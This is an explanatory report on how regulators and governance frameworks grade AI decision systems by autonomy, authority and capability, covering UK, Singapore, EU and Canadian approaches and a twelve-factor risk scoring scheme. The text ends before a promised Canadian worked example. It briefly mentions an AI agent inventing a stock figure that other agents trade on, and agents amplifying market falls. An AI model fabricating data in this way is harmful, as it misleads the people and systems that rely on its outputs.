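# How regulation treats AI decision systems according to their autonomy and authority

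## What do autonomy and authority mean for an AI decision system?

An AI decision system is software that uses artificial intelligence to judge individual cases and sometimes to act on those judgements. Banks use such systems to flag payments that may be money laundering and to score loan applicants. Carmakers use them to steer and brake cars. Legislators and regulators must decide how strictly to treat each system, and its autonomy and authority matter a great deal to that decision.

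*Autonomy* is how much a system does without a human deciding or approving at the time. *Authority* is the range of decisions and actions a system has permission to take, including limits on their value, how many people they affect and whether anyone can reverse them. Both differ from *capability*, which is what a system is able to do, with or without permission. People often confuse the three because more capable systems tend to get more freedom. Each can change without the others, so a regulator who tracks only one will miss changes in the other two.

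### One office assistant, five arrangements

Take an invented example. A small property company buys an assistant that can write letters, email them and put an electronic signature on a contract. The office manager chooses in the settings which of these functions it may use and when it needs her agreement. Over a year the arrangement changes like this:

| Arrangement | Authority | Autonomy | Capability |
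| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The assistant drafts letters; the manager corrects and sends them | Drafting letters | Low: she decides on every letter | Writing, emailing, signing |
| 2. The assistant sends each letter after she clicks "approve" | **Wider**: drafting and sending | Same | Same |
| 3. Letters leave after ten minutes unless she stops them | Same | **Higher**: no approval needed | Same |
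| 4. The supplier installs a better model that also reads foreign-language leases | Same | Same | **Greater** |
| 5. The assistant also signs contracts, after she approves each one | **Wider**: it can bind the company | Same for letters, low for contracts | Same |

In arrangement 2, the manager decides exactly as much as before, though the change looks large because the software now acts on the outside world. Arrangement 5 gives the assistant its most consequential power, but less autonomy in using it than it has for letters. The change of model in arrangement 4 is the easiest to overlook because nobody in the office changed a setting.

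Researchers have drawn the same distinctions for real systems. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a design choice that developers can make separately from capability. In their example, one program can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised, while another has many tools but asks its user before acting. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil draw a comparison with employees, who may be fully able to do a task and still need a superior's approval. They argue that a system's capability limits what a firm could let it do but doesn't determine what the firm should let it do.

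Authority has several parts. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asks in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) whether a system can reach only a sealed test area, the organisation's own databases or outside services, and whether it can change data or only read it. Another part is whether the system's actions can be reversed, which depends heavily on the setting. Zheng and colleagues count a change to stored software code as reversible, because programmers can restore the earlier version, but a command to an industrial chemical process as irreversible.

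These frameworks use different terms, which makes them easy to misread. IMDA calls authority "action-space" or "capabilities". Feng and colleagues use "agency" for something close to authority. Zheng and colleagues' "allowed autonomy" mixes autonomy and authority, because it combines how closely a human supervises with how wide the task is. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, warns against combining the two.

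### AI agents

Much recent regulatory attention has gone to *AI agents*, AI systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as databases or payment systems. The law firm Baker McKenzie gives the example of an agent that answers customer complaints and issues refunds by itself.

There is no standard definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions: OpenAI stresses that an agent completes tasks independently for its user, while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and choice of tools. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together four UK regulators, draws the boundary differently in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), excluding chatbots that only look things up but including systems that contain no language model. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026),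 no major treaty, statute or regulation contains a widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI, and lawmakers mostly regulate these systems through broader terms such as "AI system" or through industry-specific rules. Calling a product an agent therefore does little to determine its legal position.

### Recommending, deciding and executing

A system *recommends* when it proposes an answer and a person makes the final choice. It *decides* when its output determines the outcome. It *executes* when it carries out a decision, for instance by moving money. The office assistant in arrangement 2 executes decisions but doesn't make them. A credit-scoring system can decide without executing, as when a low score rules out an applicant and a clerk then posts the refusal.

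Bad advice does harm through a person who follows it, as Zheng and colleagues note, whereas a mistake by a system that executes is already an unwanted action. Retail payments are moving from advice to execution. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) observed that consumers and merchants had so far mainly used agents for recommendations and completed the transactions themselves. Technology firms, payment systems and merchants were working to automate that last step. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Mills Review, a July 2026 report from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), predicts a similar progression from AI that assists, to AI that recommends and prepares, and eventually to AI that executes within agreed boundaries.

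A system that only makes recommendations can end up making decisions more easily than the definitions suggest. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* treats interpreting and ranking information as a form of delegated authority, and financial crime work shows why. An *alert* is a transaction or customer that a bank flags for investigation as possible financial crime. Software that ranks alerts only recommends an order of work, but if investigators never reach the bottom of the list, the ranking has determined which alerts go uninvestigated.

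### Human in the loop and human on the loop

With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve an output or action before it takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, a person monitors the system and can intervene but does not approve each action. The office manager is in the loop in arrangement 2 and on the loop in arrangement 3. If she dropped the ten-minute delay and instead read the week's letters every Friday, she would be auditing the assistant, because she could no longer stop a letter from being sent.

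The software vendor Prove AI complains in *Four arrangements, one name* that company documents often use "human in the loop" without making clear which arrangement of human and AI roles it refers to. It cites a 2026 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which distinguishes "human in the loop" from "human on the loop" and adds "human out of the loop" for full autonomy and "human support" for AI that recommends while a person acts.

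One system can also combine arrangements. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale, and advises firms to require approval at selected points, such as irreversible or high-stakes actions. A person might then be in the loop for payments above a set amount and on the loop for the rest. Oversight also requires more than a reviewer's presence. In *Organisational integration is key*, New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation asks for reviewers who understand the system well enough to question its outputs and who can defend their decisions without relying on the AI's suggestion.

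### What a regulator does by classifying a system

Classifying a system means placing it in a group that carries particular legal duties. A *risk tier* is a group of systems that carry the same duties because their expected harm is similar. The duties might include testing, record-keeping or telling customers that they are dealing with AI. The group also determines who bears the duties, which may be the *provider* (the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market) or the *deployer* (the organisation that uses it). Systems in some groups need approval before they go into use.

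The FCA's guidance of November 2026 shows that an AI agent's authority can affect whether it falls under financial regulation. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that some agent products may need authorisation, the FCA's permission to carry on regulated financial business, at launch, while others may come within the rules later as they develop. The regulator is mainly concerned with agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Technology companies could come under financial regulation this way, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). For example, if a shopping assistant gains the authority to arrange credit, its maker may need authorisation even if the underlying model has not changed.

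### Three kinds of existing control

*Existing controls* are the laws, supervisory rules and internal checks that apply to an activity whether or not AI performs it. A bank system that refuses loan applications would be subject to all three.

Some rules govern a particular activity, such as lending, payments or investment, and a firm must follow them however it carries out that activity. In the UK, these include the Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The DRCF confirms that the duty already applies to firms using agentic AI. In the case of the refused applicant, activity rules govern how the bank must treat people who apply to borrow.

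Other rules, largely in data protection law, govern automated decisions about people. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office expects traceable logs and *meaningful human involvement*, which means review by a person with the competence, information, time and power to change the decision. Autonomy matters here because the rules are strictest for decisions that no person has properly reviewed.

The remaining kind is the firm's own risk management. Banks use *model risk management* to list, test, approve and monitor the models they rely on, which would include checking whether the loan system's scores predict default. International bodies are now extending such practices to AI in general. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, proposed 12 "sound practices" in June 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible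 adoption of AI* (2026) describes them as ranging from the role of the board and senior management to each stage of a system's development and use.

### The dispute over existing controls

Hardly anyone in this debate argues that AI agents escape existing law. The disagreement is over whether existing law is enough.

On one view, a system with narrow autonomy is another tool under existing controls. A customer whom a bank wrongly refuses a loan suffers the same harm whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or an AI agent made the error. Rules about outcomes already cover that harm, and the firm already answers for its tools. The four regulators in the DRCF likewise hold that a degree of autonomy in a system does not reduce the organisation's responsibility for obeying the law. The FCA says it does not plan extra regulations for AI, because existing frameworks mitigate many of the risks and a flexible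 approach suits a fast-moving technology. The banks' trade body, UK Finance (2025), warned against introducing rules before regulators understand the technology well. IAPP's *UK DRCF highlights risk-based approach to agentic AI* reports that organisations that responded to the DRCF also wanted no new primary legislation specific to agents, but asked for more clarity about how current rules apply.

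Current practice somewhat supports this view. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA, found that 80% of responding firms had deployed AI agents and only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected to let agents execute trades within a year. These figures come from an article by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网财经 (2026), *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, which adds that only about 100 firms completed the survey and that they reported on themselves.

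The opposing view is that delegating action creates risks that those controls were not designed to catch. Breeden said, "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents." She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for every action. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, read the speech as a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient.

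Several arguments support her. An agent can compare offers, accept terms and pay almost at once, and the DRCF itself concedes that a user may find this hard to follow. Mistakes can also spread between agents. IMDA describes one agent inventing a stock figure and others placing orders based on it. In financial markets, agents at different firms could respond alike to the same trigger and amplify a fall in prices, a danger that no firm would find by testing its own model alone. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that firms told the Bank of England that traditional model validation "wouldn't be sustainable" as agents multiply, and that US banking agencies have excluded generative and agentic AI from their model risk guidance. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) observes that developers bury decisions about what to delegate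 in prompts, tool descriptions and runtime settings, which a compliance officer may never read.

Much of this second case concerns agents that trade or make payments with wide autonomy, so it is weaker against a system that drafts or ranks under close supervision. The opposing case is weakest in its use of the word "narrow", because a system with low autonomy can have any amount of authority. The office assistant in arrangement 5 needs a manager's click for every contract, but each click may commit the company for years. If the manager starts approving contracts without reading them, that control is lost even though the system's settings haven't changed.

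In October 2026, the UK's FCA announced plans for a framework covering agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Some firms want more than clarification of the current rules. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that they have asked the DRCF for outcome-based rules tied to different levels of autonomy. Such rules would require regulators and firms to agree on how to distinguish those levels.

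## How are autonomy and authority measured?

Engineers were grading autonomy decades before today's AI agents existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described ten ways a person and a computer could share control of a remote undersea vehicle, ranging from the person doing everything to the computer doing everything. According to the later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the idea, held by most people at the time, that a system was either automated or not.

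The middle of the scale matters most for regulation. In the short version that later writers usually reprint, the computer at level 4 suggests one course of action. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before acting, and at level 7 it acts first and reports afterwards. A human in the loop becomes a human on the loop between levels 5 and 6, as when the office assistant stopped waiting for the manager's click and gave her ten minutes to object.

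A single automation rating works badly for a job with several parts, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) rated automation separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting.

| Function | Software that flags suspicious payments | Software that pays standing orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information | High: it reads every payment | Low: the customer enters the details |
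| Analysing it | High: it scores each payment | Low: there is almost nothing to analyse |
| Choosing what to do | Low: an investigator decides | Low: the customer decided in advance |
| Acting | Low: the investigator acts | High: it moves the money with nobody watching |

An overall rating would put both systems near the middle and hide what a regulator needs to know. Privacy rules matter most for the flagging software, because of what it reads, while payment rules matter most for the standing orders. Parasuraman and colleagues also treated the severity of a bad outcome as a separate criterion, so a high level of automation on their scheme doesn't by itself mean high risk.

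Other researchers doubt that levels are the right tool. Shneiderman (2020) objects that the 1978 scale treats automation and human control as opposites, and proposes measuring them separately so that designers can aim for high degrees of both. For example, a bank might let software block card payments by itself while a manager sets every threshold and can undo any block. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automated systems, question whether levels of automation predict anything useful for design. Their criticism matters more for designers than for regulators, because a regulator can use levels to assign duties even if they predict little about how well people and machines will work together. But the regulator then needs some other reason to believe that systems at higher levels do more harm.

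### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define their levels by what the user does. To support their claim that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability, they imagine changing only the user's role from level to level. The agent keeps the same model, tools and computer, and gets the same request to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

1. Operator: the user plans and runs the research, and the agent helps on request, for instance by summarising a document.
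2. Collaborator: the two agree on a plan and divide the work. The user can take over the agent's tasks at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and does the work but asks for the user's views. The user can comment or pause it, but may have no way to take over.
4. Approver: the agent stops only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires approval.
5. Observer: the agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise intervene.

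The example makes the claim convincing for capable agents, since a developer can always make such an agent stop and ask. But the levels don't measure authority. An agent that books meeting rooms and one that pays suppliers could both be at the level where the user is an approver. Feng and colleagues do consider the stakes, since they recommend that level for work with many lower-stakes decisions, but someone has to assess them separately.

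They also propose *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate with a given model, set of tools and working environment. An outside body, perhaps a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, would issue them. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The outside body would then run its own private tests. If the developer later added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment, the certificate would need renewing, though renewal might be quick for a minor update. A change in authority could therefore trigger a new check even if the level of autonomy stayed the same.

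Certificates might also correct a weakness in AI companies' safety policies, which often assess whether an agent can complete a dangerous task alone. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that fails alone but succeeds once somebody clicks "approve" may be about as risky as one that needs no approval.

To find an agent's level, they suggest an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it counts as level 5. If not, testers add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent passes, and the help it needed determines its level. They offer this as an early idea and report no trial of it. The method also makes an agent's level depend partly on its capability. An incompetent agent that never asks for help would need a lot of assistance to pass, so it would receive a low level, even though in use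 it would act alone and make mistakes.

### Rating permission and capability separately

Zheng and colleagues designed a scheme for ExxonMobil that avoids this problem by rating each system twice. The company's *Allowed Autonomy Levels* describe what a system has permission to do.

| Level | The person's part | What the system may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1, "hands on" | Calls the system for each task | Carry out that one task |
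| A2, "instructions on" | Makes the decisions and takes the actions | Recommend |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervises | Carry out several steps if a person approves them, or if they are reversible or have other safeguards |
| A4, "mind on" | Sets the goal and limits in advance | Pursue the goal without approval of each step, even where actions are irreversible |
| A5, "mind off" | Sets the policy | Run an operation within that policy |

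A parallel scale, from C1 to C5, describes capability. A C1 system recognises patterns, and a C2 system can reason well enough to advise. A C3 system can use tools to complete a task a person has defined. A C4 system can plan the work itself when given a goal, and a C5 system can run a whole operation and adapt as it goes.

Reviewers rate capability first. This rating limits the system's permission, so a C3 system can have permission up to A3. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable and lower the permission if it isn't. If a system is too risky even at A1, its developers have to redesign it.

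ExxonMobil has deployed two systems below the highest level each is capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can plan this work from a general request, which makes it C4, but the company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data later in the process. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is capable of A3 but is only permitted to advise, because an engineer who installs equipment of the wrong size in a well cannot easily undo the mistake.

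The two ratings let the company change a system's permission without reassessing its capability. If conditions changed, for example, the company could move the drilling system from A3 to A2, where the system would only recommend repairs. It could return the system to A3 once it was confident that it could undo bad repairs.

For a regulator, though, A3 is too broad. It covers both a system that waits for approval before every action and one that acts alone because its actions are reversible. If a bank reported that it ran a payment system at A3, its regulator could not tell from that whether a person approves the payments. The most difficult judgement, whether a risk is acceptable, also depends on ExxonMobil's internal questionnaires, so another firm could adopt the same levels and make very different decisions.

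### How to describe authority

Singapore's framework gives the most detailed official account of what an agent's authority consists of. It offers guidance to organisations and isn't a law. Singapore launched the framework, written by IMDA, in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA published an expanded version in May with examples from companies.

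IMDA's framework divides risk into how bad a failure would be and how likely one is. Most features of authority affect how bad a failure would be: which data an agent can reach, what it can change and whether anyone can reverse the change. IMDA treats autonomy as affecting how likely a failure is, because an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable than one that follows a fixed procedure. This is a good reason to measure autonomy and authority separately. An agent that follows a strict procedure may rarely go wrong, but if it can transfer large sums, one error could be very expensive.

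An agent with three approved tools can take only a few kinds of action, so listing its tools is a good way to start describing its authority. Such a list gives very little information about a "computer use" agent, which operates a screen, mouse and keyboard and can do almost anything a person could do at the same computer.

An agent with access to customers' personal details can also leak them, and the risk is greater if it stores them between sessions.

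Value limits are simple to write down. A firm can require approval for payments above a set amount, and IMDA suggests letting users add their own limits, since some are more cautious than others. IMDA gives no figures and has no separate measure of how many people an agent's actions affect. Its closest factor is the number and importance of the business processes that depend on the agent.

Whether an action can be reversed depends on its legal effects as well as on what is technically possible. An agent can easily reschedule a meeting, but it can't withdraw an email that a customer has already read. Deleting the database entry for a sale doesn't cancel the sale, and IMDA warns that a change may be hard to reverse once it has created obligations, such as a contract or a sale.

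The power to delegate is the hardest part to describe, because some agents can create other agents. IMDA recommends that permissions be narrow, limited in time and not transferable. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, and firms should record each delegation. Current identity systems handle this poorly because they are generally designed for one identifiable user with fixed permissions, while an agent may act for several people with different permissions or pass work to agents of its own.

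IMDA also advises firms to enforce limits through access controls where they can, not only through instructions to the model. So if an agent's instructions tell it not to make payments but its account still allows them, an assessor should record that it can make payments.

Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, gives an AI system narrow authority. The bank's staff must establish where a wealthy customer's money came from as part of guarding against money laundering. The system reads tax filings, company reports and property documents, then drafts a memo on the customer's source of wealth. It starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it, and each of its agents does a narrow task, such as extracting figures or checking a draft. People review the income figures and approve the final memo. The system can't accept a customer or make a decision about risk.

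Dayos, a software company, classified actions instead of systems. It scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go to an agent with no engineer involved, although a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent isn't used for the remaining 10%, which include security changes. How much the agent can do without an engineer therefore depends on the request, and a single level for the whole system would hide that.

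### Combining the factors into a risk tier

Many firms still want a single rating for the whole system. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) describes a method for producing one. An assessor chooses one of Feng and colleagues' five levels, then scores the agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve factors.

The table applies these factors to an invented bank system. The first version reads customers' transactions and ranks alerts, and an investigator decides what to do about each one. The second version also blocks payments by itself while an investigator watches and can intervene.

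| Factor | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Ranks alerts | Also blocks payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | A person is in the loop for every action | A person can intervene | No live oversight | 1 | 2 |
| Decision scope | One task | One business function | The whole enterprise | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling (how errors build up) | Separate actions | Linked steps | Continuous loops | 1 | 1 |
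| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or changes content | Executes transactions | 1 | 3 |
| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Cross-domain or outside systems | 2 | 2 |
| Blast radius (who an error could harm) | One user or a small group | A team or department | The whole enterprise or the public | 2 | 3 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory | 1 | 1 |
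| Reversibility | Full | Partial | None, or effects that spread | 1 | 2 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public | Internal or confidential | Regulated or highly valuable | 3 | 3 |
| Aggregation risk (harm from combining data) | None | Limited | Across sessions or by inference | 2 | 2 |
| Data egress (ways data can leave) | Constrained | Several, all controlled | Several tools or outside routes | 1 | 1 |
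| **Total** | | | | **17** | **22** |
| **Average** | | | | **1.42** | **1.83** |

The highest score determines the tier. A single 3 makes an agent High risk, as does full autonomy (level 5). Without a 3, a single 2 makes it Medium. An agent is Low risk only if it scores 1 on every factor, and even then a borderline case at autonomy level 3 or 4 can move up to Medium. Liu and colleagues also calculate the average score to help separate Low from Medium, but it can't, because it exceeds 1 only when some factor scores at least 2, which already rules out Low.

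Low-risk agents need basic measures such as documentation and audit logs. Medium-risk agents also need controls such as a kill switch and closer monitoring. High-risk agents may need outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and perhaps board approval.

Both versions of the bank system are High risk because both read regulated customer data, so the tier doesn't change when the system gains the power to stop people's payments. The same would happen with almost any AI that detects financial crime, since nearly all of it reads such data. The total does rise, from 17 to 22, so a bank using ARC should keep the twelve scores and compare them over time instead of recording only the tier.

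Liu and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that no number of safe features should cancel out a dangerous one. They also consider the objection that the rule is too strict and could discourage useful products. Their own examples support the objection. Of seven typical kinds of agent, they rate four High, three Medium and none Low. Even a tool that suggests the next line of code is rated Medium. Some things that matter greatly to financial regulators don't directly affect the tier. An assessor ticks a box if the agent makes credit decisions or processes financial transactions, but the box affects only which controls ARC recommends. No factor measures the value of a transaction, so permission to pay £50 and permission to pay £5 million would get the same score for action authority.

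### Systems that move between levels

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, use a very similar case to argue that fixed levels are not enough. A financial algorithm that flags possible fraud for a person to review has little authority to decide. If the same algorithm declines transactions automatically, it has much more authority and needs stronger safeguards.

Somebody has to switch on automatic declining, so a careful firm could reclassify the system at that point. In Engin and Hand's more troubling examples, nobody changes a setting, so a classification based on the system's settings would miss the shift. Doctors may come to trust a diagnostic system so much that they rarely overrule it, and it then in effect makes the decision, though officially it still advises them. Engin and Hand report the same drift in credit scoring, where reviewers increasingly deferred to software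 that lenders had classified as decision support.

One proposal is to track three things continuously: who makes the decisions, how far the system runs without human intervention, and who is accountable. Oversight would need to change at certain points, such as when people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples, or when a system moves from providing information to making decisions. A hospital could look for such points by measuring how often clinicians overrule the software.

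Law needs thresholds that people can apply. If a bank needs approval before it uses a certain kind of system, its staff must be able to work out whether a particular system is of that kind. A court may have to answer the same question years later. If the thresholds shifted with each new measurement, neither could be sure of the answer. Zheng and colleagues argue for a small number of clear levels, because lawyers and risk managers have to use them as well as engineers. They also want the levels to depend on observable behaviour, since test scores and technical details go out of date.

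Engin and Hand accept much of this. They call categories essential and warn that rules that change too quickly create uncertainty. They draw a comparison with medicine, where height and weight vary continuously but doctors still use fixed body mass index thresholds of 25 for overweight and 30 for obesity. Regulators could similarly fix the threshold in law and require firms to measure how close each system is to it.

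Engin and Hand acknowledge that there is no standard way to place a system on their three dimensions. The rate at which people overrule a system, for example, is hard to interpret. If doctors overrule the software in only 1% of cases, the software may be very accurate, or the doctors may have stopped checking.

### Do two raters give the same level?

A threshold is less useful when people apply it inconsistently, and very little is known about how consistently they do. Zheng and colleagues want different reviewers to reach the same conclusion about similar systems, but leave studying how judgements vary to future work. Liu and colleagues say that scoring with ARC is subjective, and they report no test of agreement between raters. A survey by Lassiter and Bent found that methods for evaluating agents were still limited or inconsistent in places.

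One of ARC's worked examples suggests that raters could disagree enough to change a system's tier. Liu and colleagues give agents that carry out purchases and payments a 1 for action authority, the score for systems that only read or advise. Under their own criteria, an agent with full authority to execute transactions scores 3. A second rater who followed those criteria would move the agent from Medium to High. The published rating puts the payment agent in a lower tier than a decision-support system that leaves every final decision to a person. Liu and colleagues do say that Medium is arguably the lowest suitable tier for any customer-facing transaction agent.

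Raters could also disagree about whether to rate a component or the whole system. Each component of ExxonMobil's drilling system is C3 by itself, and only the complete system is C4. Some adjacent levels are also hard to tell apart. On Feng and colleagues' scale, an agent that asks what the user wants from a report is at level 3, while one that proposes a format and asks for confirmation is at level 4, and many real agents do both. Dayos treats password resets as low in severity, but a security specialist might not, because a reset for the wrong person could let an intruder in.

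A basic test would take little work. Two people could rate the same systems independently and compare their answers. They would have to allow for agreement by chance, which can be high when most systems fall in one tier. If each rater put nine systems in ten in the High tier at random, both would choose High 81% of the time and the same lower tier up to 1% of the time, so they would agree on about 82% of systems. A bank would face this problem with ARC if nearly all its systems read regulated data, and it would learn more by comparing the raters' scores on each of the twelve factors.

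## How do laws sort AI systems into risk tiers?

Governments have tried three designs for setting workable risk thresholds. The European Union (EU) sorts AI systems by their purpose. Canada's federal government scores each system's likely impact with a questionnaire. The US Department of Defense requires extra review for weapons that can attack without further human input. This is the only one of the three designs that bases the threshold on autonomy itself.

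| | EU AI Act | Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | US Directive 3000.09 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must follow it | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU | Federal departments | The US military |
| Basis for the tier | The system's intended purpose | A score for impact | Whether a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself |
| Who assesses | The provider | The department that will use the system | Senior defence officials |
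| What follows | A ban, high-risk duties, transparency duties or nothing | One of four levels, with more duties at each | Approval before development and again before use |

### The EU: tiers by purpose

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines an AI system as one that is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Autonomy therefore helps determine whether the Act applies to a system, but not which risk tier the system belongs to. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose is on the Act's high-risk list. A system that recommends decisions and one that makes them are in the same tier if they have the same listed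 purpose.

The strictest tier is a ban, which applies even if a developer adds a human reviewer. The Act prohibits some kinds of social scoring, for example, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. Since 2 December 2026 it has also prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

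Below the bans are *high-risk* systems, which are legal but carry heavy duties. Some are in this tier because of product safety law: the AI is a safety component of a product such as a medical device, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. Others are there because their purpose appears in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
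- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections.

Only specific uses within each area are high-risk. Under essential services, for instance, Annex III lists deciding who is eligible for public benefits, scoring people's creditworthiness (except to detect fraud), pricing life and health insurance, and prioritising emergency calls. The list is exhaustive, but the Commission reviews it every year and can amend it.

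The provider determines a system's intended purpose through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This could make it easy for providers to avoid the high-risk tier by leaving sensitive uses out of these materials. The European Commission partly addresses this by counting high-risk uses as part of a general-purpose system's intended purpose if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything, especially where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding those uses in the terms of service doesn't help if the provider's marketing promotes them.

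Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Because human oversight is a requirement of the high-risk tier, providing it doesn't take a system out of that tier. Providers of systems outside the high-risk tier may still have transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated images, but many have no specific duties under the Act.

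### The exemption for minor tasks

Some software with a listed purpose does very little. For example, a program that translates benefit applications is used in deciding who is eligible, but it doesn't assess the applicants. Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt such a system from the high-risk tier if it meets any of four conditions. The examples in this table come from the European Commission.

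| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling evidence "useful" or "less useful" |
| It improves the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed document | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing officials' completed eligibility checks for quality control | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
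| It prepares for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending a decision on the claim |

All four conditions are based on the idea that the system doesn't materially influence the decision. A provider that meets one of them doesn't have to show separately that the system is harmless, so the Commission wants the conditions to be read narrowly.

A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances, reliability or behaviour. The Commission gives the example of software that checks whether a company's recruiters are following its hiring policy. Software that looks for inconsistent decisions could qualify, but it stays high-risk if it does so by evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics, because that is profiling.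 Sorting people by age alone isn't necessarily profiling, since it involves no judgement or prediction about them.

Developers might also try to qualify for the exemption by splitting a system into parts that each look harmless. Suppose one AI agent reads a benefits application, another looks up the applicant's earnings and a third compares them with the legal limit. Each task is narrow, but together they largely determine who gets paid. The Commission would treat the three as a single high-risk system, and it specifically mentions agentic systems whose parts act together. This is the closest the guidelines come to a rule about AI agents. It depends on the agents' joint purpose, so a single agent with the same purpose and much more autonomy would be in the same tier.

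### When the EU's rules apply

The high-risk rules do not yet apply. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III rules would have applied.

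| Rules | Original date | Date now in force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Bans on non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under product safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply to its category must comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits agency that starts using an AI system in early 2027 could therefore run it for more than three years without the high-risk duties, provided its design does not change significantly.

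The Commission published its draft classification guidelines on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Authorities will probably still start from it, so a provider who disagrees with one of its examples will need good reasons.

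### Canada: tiers by score

Canada's rules apply only to federal institutions, but they cover more kinds of decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests, even if an official makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that a system is covered if it supports a decision at any point in the process.

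Before using such a system, the department must answer 65 questions about its risks and 41 about what the department has done to reduce them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* turns the answers into a score.

This example uses an invented department that pays sickness benefit. Its system reads each application, checks the applicant's earnings and medical reports, and recommends whether to pay. An official then decides. The department's scores below are also invented, but the maximum scores are real.

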